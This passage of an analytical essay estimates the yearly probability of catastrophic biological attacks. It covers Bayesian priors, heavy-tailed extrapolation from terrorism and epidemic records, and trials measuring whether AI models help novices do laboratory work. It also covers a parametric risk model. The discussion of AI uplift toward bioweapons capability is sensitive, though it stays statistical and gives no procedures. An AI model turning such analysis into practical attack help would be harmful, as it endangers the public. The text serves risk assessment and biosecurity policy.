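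The choice of prior matters more than the choice of unit. Treating all values of *p* as equally likely puts half the probability on yearly risks above 50%, but hardly anyone in 2001 would have believed that a catastrophic attack was more likely than not each year. Statisticians also regard other priors as neutral, including the Jeffreys prior, which puts more weight near 0 and 1. The choice makes little difference when there is plenty of data, but Winkler and colleagues showed that it can greatly change the answer when there are zero events.

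| Method or starting belief | Chance of an attack next year |
|---|---|
| Sevilla and Erdil's version of Laplace's rule | 1/26 = 3.8% |
| Laplace's rule | 1/27 = 3.7% |
| Jeffreys prior | 1/52 = 1.9% |
| Quigley and colleagues' formula, 2/(5*n*) | 2/125 = 1.6% |
| A belief worth one attack in 100 years of data | 1/125 = 0.8% |
| An even chance that such attacks never happen, otherwise Laplace | 1/729 = 0.14% |
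| A belief worth one attack in 1,000 years of data | 1/1,025 = 0.10% |

Quigley and colleagues chose their formula to keep the largest expected error small. The 1/729 comes from a rule proposed by the biologist J. B. S. Haldane. *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* discusses this rule, which, unlike Laplace's, allows a real chance that the event never happens. Someone who starts with an even chance of "never" will, after 25 years without the event, give a 1/27 chance that it ever will happen. Multiplying this by Laplace's 1/27 chance that it happens in the next year gives 1/729. This prior might suit an analyst who suspects that no individual can do the work, but it would be a poor choice for one who thinks that a few people could and have not wanted to.

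The highest figure in the table is almost 40 times the lowest, although all of them use the same 25-year record. That record can't show which prior is right, so an analyst has to defend one with other evidence, such as how many people want to attack and how hard the work is. For the X-ray dye, Winkler and colleagues could start from the old dye's known rate, which lowered the estimate to 0.022% and the upper bound from 1.8% to 0.11%. Analysts of catastrophic attacks have no comparable older rate to start from.

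### How little the record separates rival estimates

The quiet years are still evidence. An analyst can measure their strength by asking how probable they would be under each estimate.

| Yearly risk | Chance of 25 quiet years |
|---|---|
| 0.03% | 99% |
| 0.3% | 93% |
| 1.5% | 69% |
| 3% | 47% |
| 10% | 7% |

Surveys of experts have produced estimates of 0.3% and 1.5% a year. The run of years without an event has probability 0.93 under the lower estimate and 0.69 under the higher one, so it should shift the odds toward the lower estimate by a factor of 1.35, the likelihood ratio. Someone who started at even odds between the two would end up 58% confident in the lower one. The run would have to last about 190 years for the ratio to reach ten to one.

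A single attack would be much stronger evidence, because an attack in any given year is five times as likely under the higher estimate. It would cancel out the evidence from more than 130 years without an attack. The record is therefore a good reason to reject an estimate of 10% or 20% a year, but it supports estimates of 0.03% and 1.5% almost equally well.

### Extrapolating from smaller attacks

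Another approach is to extrapolate from smaller events, which are common enough to count. For example, earthquakes one point stronger on the Richter scale are about ten times rarer, and engineers use this pattern to help plan for earthquakes larger than any in the local record.

Many such patterns follow a power law, in which the chance that an event reaches size *x* or more is proportional to *x* raised to a negative power. This produces a heavy tail, like the one Clauset and Young found in the severity of terrorist attacks.

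Clauset and Woodard (2013) used this pattern in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events* to assess how surprising the attacks of 11 September 2001 were. Their data covered 13,274 deadly attacks worldwide from 1968 to 2007. They counted the destruction in New York as one event with 2,749 deaths and removed it so it could not influence the result. The largest remaining attack, a set of truck bombings in Iraq, had killed about 500.

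A simplified version of the calculation uses only the 994 attacks that killed at least ten people. Among these, attacks ten times as deadly were about 25 times rarer. If that pattern holds, an attack that kills at least ten people has a chance of (2,749/10)^−1.4, or about 0.04%, of killing 2,749 or more. With 994 attacks, the expected number that deadly is 0.38, and the chance of at least one is 32%.

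The full method also allowed for uncertainty about the curve. Clauset and Woodard drew a new list of attacks at random from the real one, so some attacks could appear more than once and others not at all. They fitted a curve to the new list, calculated the chance of an attack as large as the one in New York, and repeated this 10,000 times. Because several kinds of curve fitted the data about equally well, they did this for each kind.

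| Curve | Chance of at least one such attack, 1968–2007 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Power law, with the data deciding where the tail begins | 35% | 18–67% |
| Power law, tail beginning at ten deaths | 30% | 20–41% |
| Stretched exponential | 19% | 12–27% |
| Log-normal | 11% | 6–17% |

They concluded that an attack on that scale was not a statistical outlier, even though this one killed more than five times as many people as the next largest. Extrapolation worked well here, whereas someone who looked only at the largest previous attack would have thought the event almost impossible.

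Forecasting was harder because the answer depends heavily on how many attacks there will be. For 2012 to 2021, the three kinds of curve gave a 19–46% chance of another such attack if the world continued to have about 2,000 deadly attacks a year, and 4–12% if the number fell to 400. *Rare Events* (2009), a study by JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, had applied an earlier version of the same curve to the next decade and got only 7%, mainly because it assumed about 240 attacks a year.

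Clauset and Woodard also separated the attacks by weapon. For chemical and biological weapons together, they put the chance of an attack with at least 2,749 deaths over the 40 years at 2.3%, with an interval from 0 to 8.5%. These attacks had a heavier tail than shootings or bombings, but were so rare at every size that they added little to the total. The 2.3% is a poor base rate for biological catastrophe because it mixes poisons with diseases and uses a threshold far below the 100,000 deaths in many expert surveys. Clauset and Woodard also urged strong caution about using such figures to predict the future.

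### Why the average of past harms is usually too low

Heavy tails also affect estimates of the number of deaths, the other half of an expected-loss calculation. Suppose that 99 biological attacks in 100 kill ten people each and the other one kills a million. The true average is (0.99 × 10) + (0.01 × 1,000,000), or about 10,010 deaths per attack. An analyst with a record of 23 attacks, the number of biological uses in START's POICN database, has a 79% chance of seeing none of the large kind. The average in that record would be ten deaths, about a thousandth of the true figure. If the record includes one large attack, the average is more than 43,000, over four times the true figure. Averaged over many such analysts, the errors cancel out, but most of the analysts would get a figure that is far too low.

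In *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, Cirillo and Taleb (2020) looked for this effect in 72 epidemics since 429 BC that each killed more than 1,000 people. The median death toll was 76,000, but the average was 4.9 million, and the three deadliest epidemics (the Black Death, the Plague of Justinian and the 1918 influenza) accounted for almost three-quarters of all the deaths.

They fitted a curve to the epidemics with more than about 200,000 deaths, roughly a third of the list. Its tail parameter was 1.62, which means that far out in the tail, epidemics ten times as deadly are only about four times rarer. Each tenfold step up in size therefore adds more to the expected toll than the one before, and if the curve went on for ever, the average death toll would be infinite. In Clauset and Woodard's data, attacks ten times as deadly were 25 times rarer, so each step added less than the one before.

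No epidemic can kill more people than are alive, so Cirillo and Taleb took the world population, then about 7.7 billion, as the upper limit on deaths. They rescaled the death tolls mathematically so that this limit lay at infinity, fitted a curve to the rescaled figures, and converted the result back. This raised the average for all epidemics on their list from 4.9 million to 7 million deaths. An analyst who put the yearly chance of a deliberate epidemic that killed at least 1,000 people at 0.1%, and expected it to resemble the natural ones, would then estimate the expected loss at 7,000 lives a year instead of 4,900.

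The correction is small compared with the thousandfold error in the invented example, because the list already contains the Black Death. The record of biological attacks contains no event that large, so its average could be much further from the true value.

In *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails*, Taleb (2020) goes further and concludes that nobody should base decisions about such risks on an average or any other single estimate. This is sound advice about averages taken directly from the record. It is harder to follow when an official has to compare the cost of a precaution with the harm it might prevent, because that comparison requires some assumption about the tail.

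### Objections to joining the small events to the large

Extrapolation is doubtful mainly because small and large events may not have the same causes. The number of deaths from a toxin depends on how much of it reaches people, while the number from an epidemic depends on how the disease spreads and how governments respond. Extending a curve from small toxin attacks to a million deaths would therefore mean estimating the chance of a kind of event that is absent from the data.

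Clauset and Woodard found that the power law held across different weapons, decades and types of terrorist group, which suggests that large attacks need no special explanation. But nearly all of these attacks used guns, bombs or fire, so the finding does not show that attacks with a contagious disease follow the same power law. Paddock's *Editorial* (2013) reports that other statisticians questioned how best to model extreme events, and whether terrorist attacks are independent of one another and come from a single unchanging distribution. *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"* (2014) also objects to predicting rare events from previous history alone.

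If the causes do differ, the overall curve for terrorism could be too low or too high. It combines many kinds of attack, and a kind that has never occurred contributes nothing to it, however deadly it would be. JASON gave the example of a terrorist nuclear weapon. Leaving out such an attack could make the curve far too low. The curve could also be too high if starting an epidemic is so difficult that no lone actor ever manages it.

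Fitted tails also rest on few cases, and the estimates can change with the choice of data. For economically developed countries alone, Clauset and Woodard estimated a 3% chance of an attack as large as New York's over the 40 years when they fitted a curve to all deadly attacks, and 23% when they fitted it only to attacks with at least ten deaths. Cirillo and Taleb's tail contained about 25 epidemics, and its parameter of 1.62 had a standard error of 0.52. They tested it by changing every death toll by up to 20%, and by leaving out up to seven epidemics at random, 10,000 times each. The parameter always stayed above 1, the level at which the uncapped average becomes infinite. So no single doubtful figure from the Middle Ages produced the result, but the sample is still small, and Cirillo and Taleb conceded that with more data the average might prove finite. *Scientific comment on "Tail risk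 of contagious diseases"* (2020) found that a log-normal curve, which always has a finite average, fitted the whole list of epidemics well. It nearly coincided with a power law over most of the tail and gave lower probabilities only for the most extreme epidemics, where there are hardly any cases to decide between them.

Physical limits on the size of an event also make estimation harder. An earthquake can release only so much energy, and a disease may stop spreading long before it reaches everyone. Cirillo and Taleb set their limit at the world population, the highest possible, and their result depends on that choice. In their formula, a limit ten times lower would cut the average for the large epidemics by more than half. Biologists might be able to justify a lower limit for a particular disease, but they could not derive it from the list of past epidemics.

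### JASON on testing such predictions

The US Department of Defense asked JASON whether scientific models could anticipate terrorist attacks with weapons of mass destruction. JASON answered that no credible method yet existed. Its main reason was that nobody can validate a predictive model of an event that has not occurred, and that "unvalidated models cannot be relied upon". JASON also called misguided the advice of some people that the threat was urgent enough to justify using models without the usual scientific tests.

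The objection is strongest against models meant to predict who will attack or when. JASON was more open to estimates of long-run risk and set three conditions for them. A model should predict small events that happen often enough for researchers to check it. It should specify how the frequency of small events relates to that of large ones. Its users should then examine whether the large events come from the same distribution as the small ones, though they cannot prove it. Clauset and Woodard's work on terrorism as a whole comes close to meeting these conditions. A similar model of biological attacks could be checked against very few small events.

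Later researchers tried to loosen the requirement. *Validating Terrorism Risk Assessment Models*, by Lathrop and Ezell, describes a special definition of validation for cases with no observed events. It may help a government reject badly built models, but it cannot show that a predicted probability of 0.3% is more accurate than one of 1.5%.

For bioterrorism, JASON suggested looking for more frequent events that might be related to a large attack. Researchers could count hoaxes, threats and attempts to obtain restricted materials, and test whether these rise and fall with failed plots and small attacks. If they did, analysts would have something to check year by year. JASON warned that the counts might mislead, because some groups hide their work on biological weapons and others exaggerate it.

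## Whether past rarity still predicts the future

Every estimate based on the historical record assumes that whatever kept attacks rare in the past still does. Suppose only experienced climbers can reach the summit of a mountain. Two hundred people climb it each year, and in 50 years one of them has fallen to his death. Then a company opens a cable car that brings 20,000 visitors a year. The old rate of one death in 50 years no longer predicts how many people will die, but the record still shows one death in 10,000 climbs. If the visitors fall as often as the climbers did, about two will die each year. If they are five times as likely to fall, about ten will, and if a railing keeps them all from falling, none will.

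Some people think the base rate for biological attacks no longer predicts future risk. They argue that attacks were rare because hardly anyone had both the skill and the wish to kill on a large scale. In their view, technology is now spreading the skill, so more people will have both and the old rate will be too low.

### Ord's version and Amodei's

The philosopher Toby Ord argues in *The Precipice* (2020) and a later interview (main passages from both quoted in Thorstad 2023, *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)*) that people who want to cause global destruction are very rare but do exist. He gives Aum Shinrikyo as the best example. As biotechnology becomes cheaper and easier, he argues, the pool of people able to use it could grow thousands or millions of times larger, and so could the chance that it contains such a person. Ord put the chance of an engineered pandemic causing an existential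 catastrophe (human extinction or a collapse from which civilisation never recovers) by 2100 at 1 in 30.

Dario Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay of January 2026, builds on a warning that the computer scientist Bill Joy gave about 25 years earlier, of "a surprising and terrible empowerment of extreme individuals". Amodei, who runs Anthropic, argues that the ability to start an epidemic and the motive to do so are probably negatively correlated today. Someone with the ability is likely to have a doctorate, a promising career, a disciplined personality and a great deal to lose, and such people seldom want to kill strangers. Amodei fears that AI will break this correlation by giving a disturbed loner the abilities of a trained virologist.

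In the mountain example, Ord's and Amodei's arguments both depend on visitors going past the railing. Beyond that, Ord's requires only that the number of visitors increase. Amodei adds that the visitors will be more reckless than the climbers, which would make the risk grow faster than the number of people with the skill.

### Whether instructions can replace experience

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies biodefence at George Mason University, doubts that the skill is spreading nearly as fast as people fear. In *Barriers to bioweapons* (2012), she argued from the history of the American and Soviet programmes that gathering the necessary information and expertise does not guarantee a working weapon. Much depends on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and that written instructions do not fully convey.

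She applies this view to AI in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*. Her main example is an anthrax weapon that Soviet scientists designed in Russia. They sent samples and extensive instructions to a factory in Kazakhstan, but its staff could not produce the weapon until the designers came to work beside them. Adapting the process to the new site took three more years. The effort lasted five years in total, and the result still differed from the original.

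Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that AI cannot easily supply the skills and knowledge the factory lacked. Some skills are so habitual that people don't realize they have them, and some knowledge belongs to a team and is lost when the team breaks up. A novice cannot tell when a model's advice is wrong, and even correct advice comes only as text. She adds that since the 1980s people have expected each new technology to put biological weapons within reach of amateurs, and that most assessments consider only the earliest stage of the work.

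Her history is strong evidence that state weapons were hard to copy, even for professionals with a government behind them. It is weaker evidence about a lone actor who wants to start an epidemic. The Soviet factory had to make a military weapon in bulk, which an epidemic may not require because the disease spreads by itself. The factory also succeeded eventually, so the missing knowledge only delayed its work. But the factory had help from the weapon's designers, which a lone actor would not have.

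SecureBio, a research group that studies biological risks from AI, takes the opposite view. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) object to treating all practical skills as one barrier. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, and can learn to recognise common failures in weeks to months, but needs years to learn to diagnose undocumented ones. American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and biomedicine in 2022, and some 7,500 students a year enter an international competition to engineer living organisms.

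Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and SecureBio agree that expert judgement takes years to acquire but disagree about whether an attacker needs it. Jia and colleagues think that the simplest route to serious harm requires only basic laboratory skills, while Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thinks that each stage requires its own expertise and that fitting the stages together is a further problem. Outsiders have little way to check who is right because publicly describing the simplest route would be dangerous.

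Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, also think that relying on tacit knowledge as a barrier creates a false sense of security. They cite the Norwegian extremist Anders Breivik, who did complex chemical work to build a bomb. His case shows that a determined individual can learn difficult practical skills outside any institution, but it is weaker evidence about biology, where the worker also has to keep organisms alive.

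Automation might remove the need to learn the skill. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) describes a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents turn plain-language requests into experiments and run the equipment. The person making the request does not need the skill, because the people who built and maintain the laboratory supply it. They also prepared the materials and stepped in when equipment failed. Turner notes that the study does not show that novices could do dangerous work this way. The operators of such a laboratory can also refuse a request, a safeguard that is missing when attackers do the work themselves.

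### What happened when novices used AI in a laboratory

By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on written troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), a research group that tests AI systems. But nobody knew how much such models would help a beginner do the laboratory work itself.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial, run by the research nonprofit Active Site, of whether AI models help novices with laboratory work. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience worked alone on five tasks, in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and leading AI models, with the developers' safety filters switched off, and the other 76 to use the internet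 only. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory but no instructions, so they had to work out which methods and materials to use. The scientists who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

The trial's three core tasks used a harmless virus and together modelled how to produce a virus from its genetic sequence. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the success rate for each task.

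| Task | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring genetic material | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

Four people in the AI group and five in the internet group completed all three core tasks. The difference was not statistically significant, and with so few successes the trial could not estimate the size of the effect precisely. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the AI group's success rate to the internet group's ran from about 0.25 to 2.6. Hong and colleagues had planned for much higher success rates, and forecasters had expected 27% with AI and 12% without. They calculated that, at the observed rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the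 odds of success.

The AI group did get further within the tasks. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and a larger share of the AI group than of the comparison group completed each of 21 steps. In an analysis they added afterwards, they pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Amodei gives a higher figure, reporting that Anthropic's measurements in mid-2025 suggested models were perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in several relevant areas. The two estimates are compatible, given the width of the interval.

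The trial offers some evidence for both sides of the dispute about tacit knowledge. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which suggests that they needed to see the work done. The AI group also found the models less helpful as the weeks passed. But more than half of the internet-only group grew cells, a task the researchers had expected to be hard without a mentor.

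Five of the 76 people without AI, about one in 15, completed the core tasks, so some beginners could do the work even before AI. But they had advantages that a lone actor would lack. The trial supplied the laboratory and materials and simplified some of the work, and participants did not have to join the steps into one continuous process. The participants were mostly undergraduates, half of them from biological fields, and on average they attended 37 of the 39 sessions, a persistence that the disturbed loner Amodei describes might lack.

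### How far the trial applies to newer models

The trial tested models from mid-2025, and the models of late 2026 are much stronger. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), an analysis by SecureBio and the research institute RAND, examines the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models to see what went wrong. It concentrates on the DNA task, in which participants had to make some choices at a computer before starting work at the bench.

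Of the 77 people in the AI group, 60 requested materials for this task. The original analysis counted 56 of them as having requested the right ones, but only 12 succeeded, so poor manual technique seemed to be the main problem. Rodriguez and colleagues found that many of the 56 had requested several possible materials and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people used an approach that could have worked. The 12 successes were 41% of that group, compared with 21% of the 56.

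If all 60 had used a workable approach and 41% of them had succeeded, about 25 people would have completed the task, or 32% of the AI group, compared with 18% of the internet group. This estimate is probably too high, because the people who chose a workable approach may also have been better at lab work. Still, bad advice could have hidden much of the benefit of AI. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make the key mistakes.

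Their reanalysis is evidence about the quality of the advice, but it cannot replace a new trial in which people do the laboratory work. Active Site says it intends to repeat the study as models improve. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review published in September, still relied on the mid-2025 trial when it discussed novices doing laboratory work. The trial's result should therefore not reassure anyone about current models, though it does not show that they are dangerous either.

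AI helped novices far more when the work was entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested people on eight sets of difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten participants from fields such as English and philosophy alternated between working with and without AI. Another 47, who had technical backgrounds and could program, mostly did one task each under one condition. AI raised accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio, and accuracy with AI was about three and a half times as high as without it.

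Novices with AI beat experts without it on three of the four question sets that had expert scores. The comparison was somewhat uneven because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. The models alone often did better than the novices using them, so more practised users might have done better. On one task, the researchers gave both groups the key scientific paper, and AI made no significant difference. The researchers suspect that AI would have helped there mainly by finding the paper.

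At 17% accuracy, most answers were wrong, and a project with many steps needs many right answers. Even so, the study shows that AI can narrow the knowledge gap between novices and specialists. How much that matters depends on how much of the remaining difficulty is in hands-on laboratory work.

### Why trained biologists have not attacked

Large numbers of people already have at least some of the relevant skill. Even at half the 2022 rate, American universities would have produced about 1.6 million biology graduates over 25 years. None is publicly known to have deliberately started an epidemic. One explanation is that the wish to do so is extraordinarily rare, in which case even a much larger pool of skilled people might contain nobody who would act.

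If the graduates finished at a steady rate, they have had an average of 12.5 years each since graduating, or about 20 million person-years. The rule of three divides three by that total, which gives an upper bound of 0.15 attacks per million graduates per year. If AI gave 100 million people the same ability, the same bound would allow 15 attacks a year. The true number could be close to zero, but the absence of attacks by a small group cannot rule out attacks by a much larger one. Many of the graduates could not have started an epidemic, so the bound for people who could is higher.

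Amodei instead attributes the biologists' restraint to their long training, which he thinks filters out most people who are impulsive, unstable or consumed by a grievance. If he is right, the record of trained biologists is weak evidence of how people who acquire the ability without the training would behave. He points to school shootings, which require little skill and attract low-skilled people.

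Amodei acknowledges a difficulty for this explanation, which is that many terrorists are relatively well educated. He replies that anyone who succeeds at a hard attack must be capable, even if ability and motive are negatively correlated overall. That works for difficult attacks, but most terrorists use guns and simple bombs, which require much less ability. If terrorists as a whole are well educated, education may not filter out political violence as well as he assumes, though it could still filter out violence driven by personal rage.

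The newcomers may also resemble today's biologists more than Amodei expects, at least at first. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that people with some university training in biology may gain more from AI than complete novices, because they ask better questions and can judge the answers. Amodei thinks that models are approaching the point where, without safeguards, they could help someone with a science or engineering degree outside biology. Such people have already shown some of the discipline that he argues keeps experts peaceful. The number of capable people would therefore grow before the kind of people in the group changed much, which fits Ord's version better than Amodei's.

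### Thorstad's reply to Ord

Thorstad, a philosopher, thinks Ord has not supported the 1 in 30 estimate. Ord asks what will happen when the pool of people able to cause a pandemic grows to include a group like Aum, and Thorstad replies that a question is not an argument. Showing that some people have the motive does not show that technology will soon give them the means. Thorstad also denies that Aum sought to destroy humanity. He cites a study in which Catherine Jefferson and colleagues call it a myth that terrorists want biological weapons for mass-casualty attacks.

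These objections are strongest against Ord's claim, which was about the end of humanity or of civilisation. They apply less to an epidemic that kills 100,000 people. Aum released nerve agent in a crowded subway, so it was willing to kill many people, whether or not it wanted to kill everyone. The claim about terrorists in general also allows for a few exceptions, and Ord's argument is about those exceptions.

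A reader who commented on Thorstad's post pointed out that Ord's estimate runs to 2100, and that amateur biology in 2085 may be very different from amateur biology in 2023. Nobody could have empirical evidence about it yet, so the reader argued that the lack of evidence is no reason for comfort. Another commenter thought past data could still help. Researchers could, for example, check whether laboratory accidents became more common as the cost of reading DNA fell, and extend the trend. The same commenter noted that vaccines and protective equipment would improve too, and found Ord's figure high and hard to justify.

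The first commenter is right that a record from one technological period cannot settle the risk in another. This removes a reason to think the risk is low, but it doesn't support any particular higher figure. Thorstad can accept that the past is a poor guide to 2085 and still ask what the 1 in 30 estimate is based on.

### Whether people who want mass death would choose disease

The number of people with both skill and motive grows only if some of those who want to kill would choose a biological weapon. Amodei says the best objection to his own view is the gap between what models make possible and what attackers actually do, and that he has rarely seen anyone raise it. Disease might infect the attacker, is hard to aim at particular people, and doesn't fit the military fantasies that attract many violent men. An attack might also take months of patient work, which many disturbed people could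 not sustain.

Evidence from past attackers supports part of this objection. Breivik had the patience to build a bomb, but he killed 69 of his 77 victims with guns. Amodei observes that murderers copy one another. Serial killing was common in the 1970s and 1980s, and mass shootings became more common from the 1990s, although he sees no technological change that explains the shift. If imitation matters this much, a new capability could go unused for years, or its use could spread quickly after one notorious success, so the attacks would not be independent events with a steady yearly probability.

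Amodei nevertheless considers this flimsy protection. The motives of disturbed people can change without warning, and organised terrorists, such as the hijackers of 11 September 2001, have shown great patience. Anyone who wants to kill as many people as possible has an obvious reason to consider disease. Amodei would bet against an immediate attack once the means became widely available, but thinks the risk becomes serious when added up over millions of people and a few years.

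That sum depends on how likely each capable person is to attack, which nobody has measured. Suppose that AI gives ten million people the ability, and that each has a one in 100 million chance of carrying out an attack in a given year. The chance of at least one attack in five years is then about 39%. If each person's chance is one in ten billion, it is 0.5%. Amodei is right that one attack is enough to cause a disaster, even if the motive is very rare. But whether to expect an attack once in a decade or once in a thousand years depends on how rare the motive is, and we can't learn that from evidence that AI has spread the skill.

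### When to abandon a base rate

Adjusting a base rate means multiplying the old figure by some factor. An analyst who had settled on 0.1% a year and then learned that AI doubled every plotter's chance of success would move to about 0.2%. This makes sense while roughly the same kinds of people are making roughly the same number of attempts. If the next attack would probably come from people who could not have appeared in the old record at all, it makes sense to abandon the rate.

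Higher scores on written tests would not be enough to justify that step. Models were already beating most virologists on such tests in early 2025, and people who used them in the laboratory that summer did only slightly better than those who did not. Repeating the Active Site trial with current models would be far more informative. If half the novices with AI completed the core tasks, and few of those without it did, the old figures on how often outsiders fail would no longer apply. The result would be more convincing if the trial also included joining the steps together, which the first one left out.

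Evidence from real cases could also justify abandoning the rate. For years, Binder's database recorded only toxin attacks. If police began to find people without training or backing who had made real progress with a contagious organism, that would be a clear break with the past, even if none of them had succeeded. A jump in serious attempts from a few a year to dozens would also be a clear break, unless it came merely from closer surveillance. This evidence might arrive too late, because the first clear case could be the catastrophe.

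By these standards, the public evidence in late 2026 justifies raising the old rate but not yet discarding it. The case for discarding it is stronger for skill than for motive, because AI models have improved greatly since the only large laboratory trial, while there is no comparable evidence that more people want to cause an epidemic. An analyst can therefore stop relying on the old failure rate but still use past plots to estimate how many people might try.

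If an analyst treated everything before the end of 2025 as irrelevant, only one year without a catastrophic attack would remain, and Sevilla and Erdil's version of Laplace's rule would put the chance of such an attack in the next year at 50%, which hardly anyone believes. People who say that the past no longer applies therefore need another basis for their number. They usually estimate separately how many people will try and how likely each is to succeed.

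## Building a probability from its parts

Analysts can estimate the chance of a biological attack from the number of people who might try and the obstacles in front of them. The same method can estimate how many of a town's 10,000 teenagers will become airline pilots, even if nobody has counted the town's pilots before. If 5% of the teenagers apply to flying school, 40% of the applicants get in and half of those finish, the answer is 10,000 × 0.05 × 0.4 × 0.5, or 100. Each share is easier to check than the final number, and people who disagree about the answer can find out which share they disagree about.

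Each share has to be measured among the people who got through the earlier stages. If half of all applicants pass a written exam and half pass a flying test, a quarter pass both only if the two results are unrelated. If the same people pass each test, half of all applicants pass both. An analyst who overlooks such a link can greatly underestimate the chance of an attack.

### Righetti's six parameters

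Righetti applied this method to epidemics that a lone actor starts and that kill more than 10,000 people within three years. The model has six parameters:

- the number of people with enough money to try
- the share of them able to do the laboratory work
- the share of those who would get past the other obstacles, including the police
- the share of those who would try in a given year
- the chance that an attack becomes an epidemic
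- the number of deaths if it does

The first four differ between biologists with doctorates and laboratory training, people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering, and everyone else. The table shows the product of Righetti's central values for each group.

| | Biology PhDs | Science graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with enough money | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
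| Share able to do the laboratory work | 20% | 1% | 0.05% |
| Share who would get past other obstacles | 65% | 26% | 26% |
| People who could carry out an attack | 19,500 | 52,000 | 26,000 |
| Attempts per million such people per year | 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Attacks per year | 0.0059 | 0.0016 | 0.0003 |

The bottom row adds up to 0.0077 attacks a year, or about one every 130 years. Righetti gives each attack a 20% chance of becoming an epidemic, so the yearly chance of an epidemic is about 0.15%.

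Righetti's summary mislabels the third row as the share who "would still be caught or otherwise stopped". The detailed calculation correctly uses the same figures as success rates. In that calculation, about 33,000 biology PhDs can do the laboratory work, and 22,000 of them, or two-thirds, remain after this stage. If two-thirds had been stopped, only 11,000 would remain. Taking the label literally for all three groups would give more than 230,000 capable people, whereas Righetti reports 89,000, close to the 97,500 in the table.

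None of these values is certain, so Righetti gave each a range and ran a simulation that drew a value from each range, multiplied them together, and repeated this 100,000 times. The median result was 0.15% a year, and 90% of the results lay between 0.02% and 1.4%.

Righetti then changed some of the values to represent a future AI system that enables an extra 10% of science graduates to do the laboratory work and helps people write attack plans that a panel of experts rates as satisfactory. In this scenario, the yearly chance of an epidemic rises to 1.0%, with a range of 0.15% to 13%, without further safeguards. The Active Site trial found no such gain in laboratory success with mid-2025 models, so the 1.0% is a conditional forecast and does not describe the risk from those models.

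In the AI scenario, the number of capable people rises elevenfold, to 981,000, but the chance of an epidemic rises only sevenfold. The increase is smaller because biology PhDs account for three-quarters of the attacks in the baseline, and Righetti assumed that AI would only double their success in the laboratory. Science graduates gain far more from AI and become the largest source of risk.

### Where the numbers come from

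Two of the parameters rest mainly on counts. Righetti estimated the number of people by scaling American statistics on degrees and wealth up to the world. The estimate of deaths drew mainly on the record of natural epidemics, which suggested a range of 100,000 to 10 million and an average of about 2.5 million. Even here, the average depends heavily on the worst cases. Most of the sources Righetti compared gave averages between 1 million and 4.5 million deaths, but excluding epidemics that kill more than 100 million people lowered these to between 0.4 million and 1.1 million.

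Two other estimates use base rates from other kinds of crime. To judge how many capable people would get past the practical obstacles, Righetti looked at plots against American presidents, of which 2 in 32 injured the target, and at sophisticated robberies, of which 18 in 23 succeeded. The first rate seemed too low for this purpose and the second too high. Righetti then raised the estimate for novices, because anyone who had managed the laboratory work would probably be more capable than most.

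The share who try comes from Righetti's reference classes for rare violence, such as the presidential plots. Some specialists gave much higher figures, up to 100 attempts per million biology PhDs a year. With the 19,500 capable PhDs in the table, that would mean about two attempts a year and an epidemic every two or three years, which the historical record contradicts. Righetti suspected that some of these specialists had misunderstood the question. A base rate can be useful for checking an estimate even when it cannot supply one.

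The remaining two parameters depend mostly on judgements about things nobody had observed. When Righetti wrote, no public trial had measured how well novices do this kind of laboratory work. The main source was *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025), which surveyed 46 specialists and 22 superforecasters, generalists with a record of accurate forecasts in tournaments. Their answers about laboratory success differed by several powers of ten.

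Success in the laboratory also depends on how long people persist. Righetti assumed that of those willing to spend a month on an attack, about a third would continue for three months and 8% for a year. But the survey's median answers imply that almost two-thirds of the science graduates who succeed would need at least a year. An AI model that helps only the most persistent people would therefore change the total less than one that lets people succeed before they lose interest.

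The 20% chance that an attack becomes an epidemic is the hardest part of the estimate to check. Righetti multiplied three judgements, of 40%, 50% and 80%, and rounded the result up from 16%. These judgements draw heavily on private conversations with experts, and Righetti withheld much of the reasoning because it could help an attacker. This secrecy is sensible, but it prevents outsiders from judging whether 20% is more reasonable than 2%.

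### Changing the share who try

The chance of an epidemic is proportional to the share of people who try to cause one. If that share is ten times higher in every group, the yearly chance rises from 0.15% to 1.5%, or from about once in 670 years to once in 67. If it is ten times lower, the chance falls to 0.015%, or once in 6,700 years. Varying this share alone therefore gives a slightly wider range than Righetti's full range of 0.02% to 1.4%. Changes of this size are well within what the evidence allows, since Righetti's range for biology PhDs runs from 0.03 to 3 attempts per million a year.

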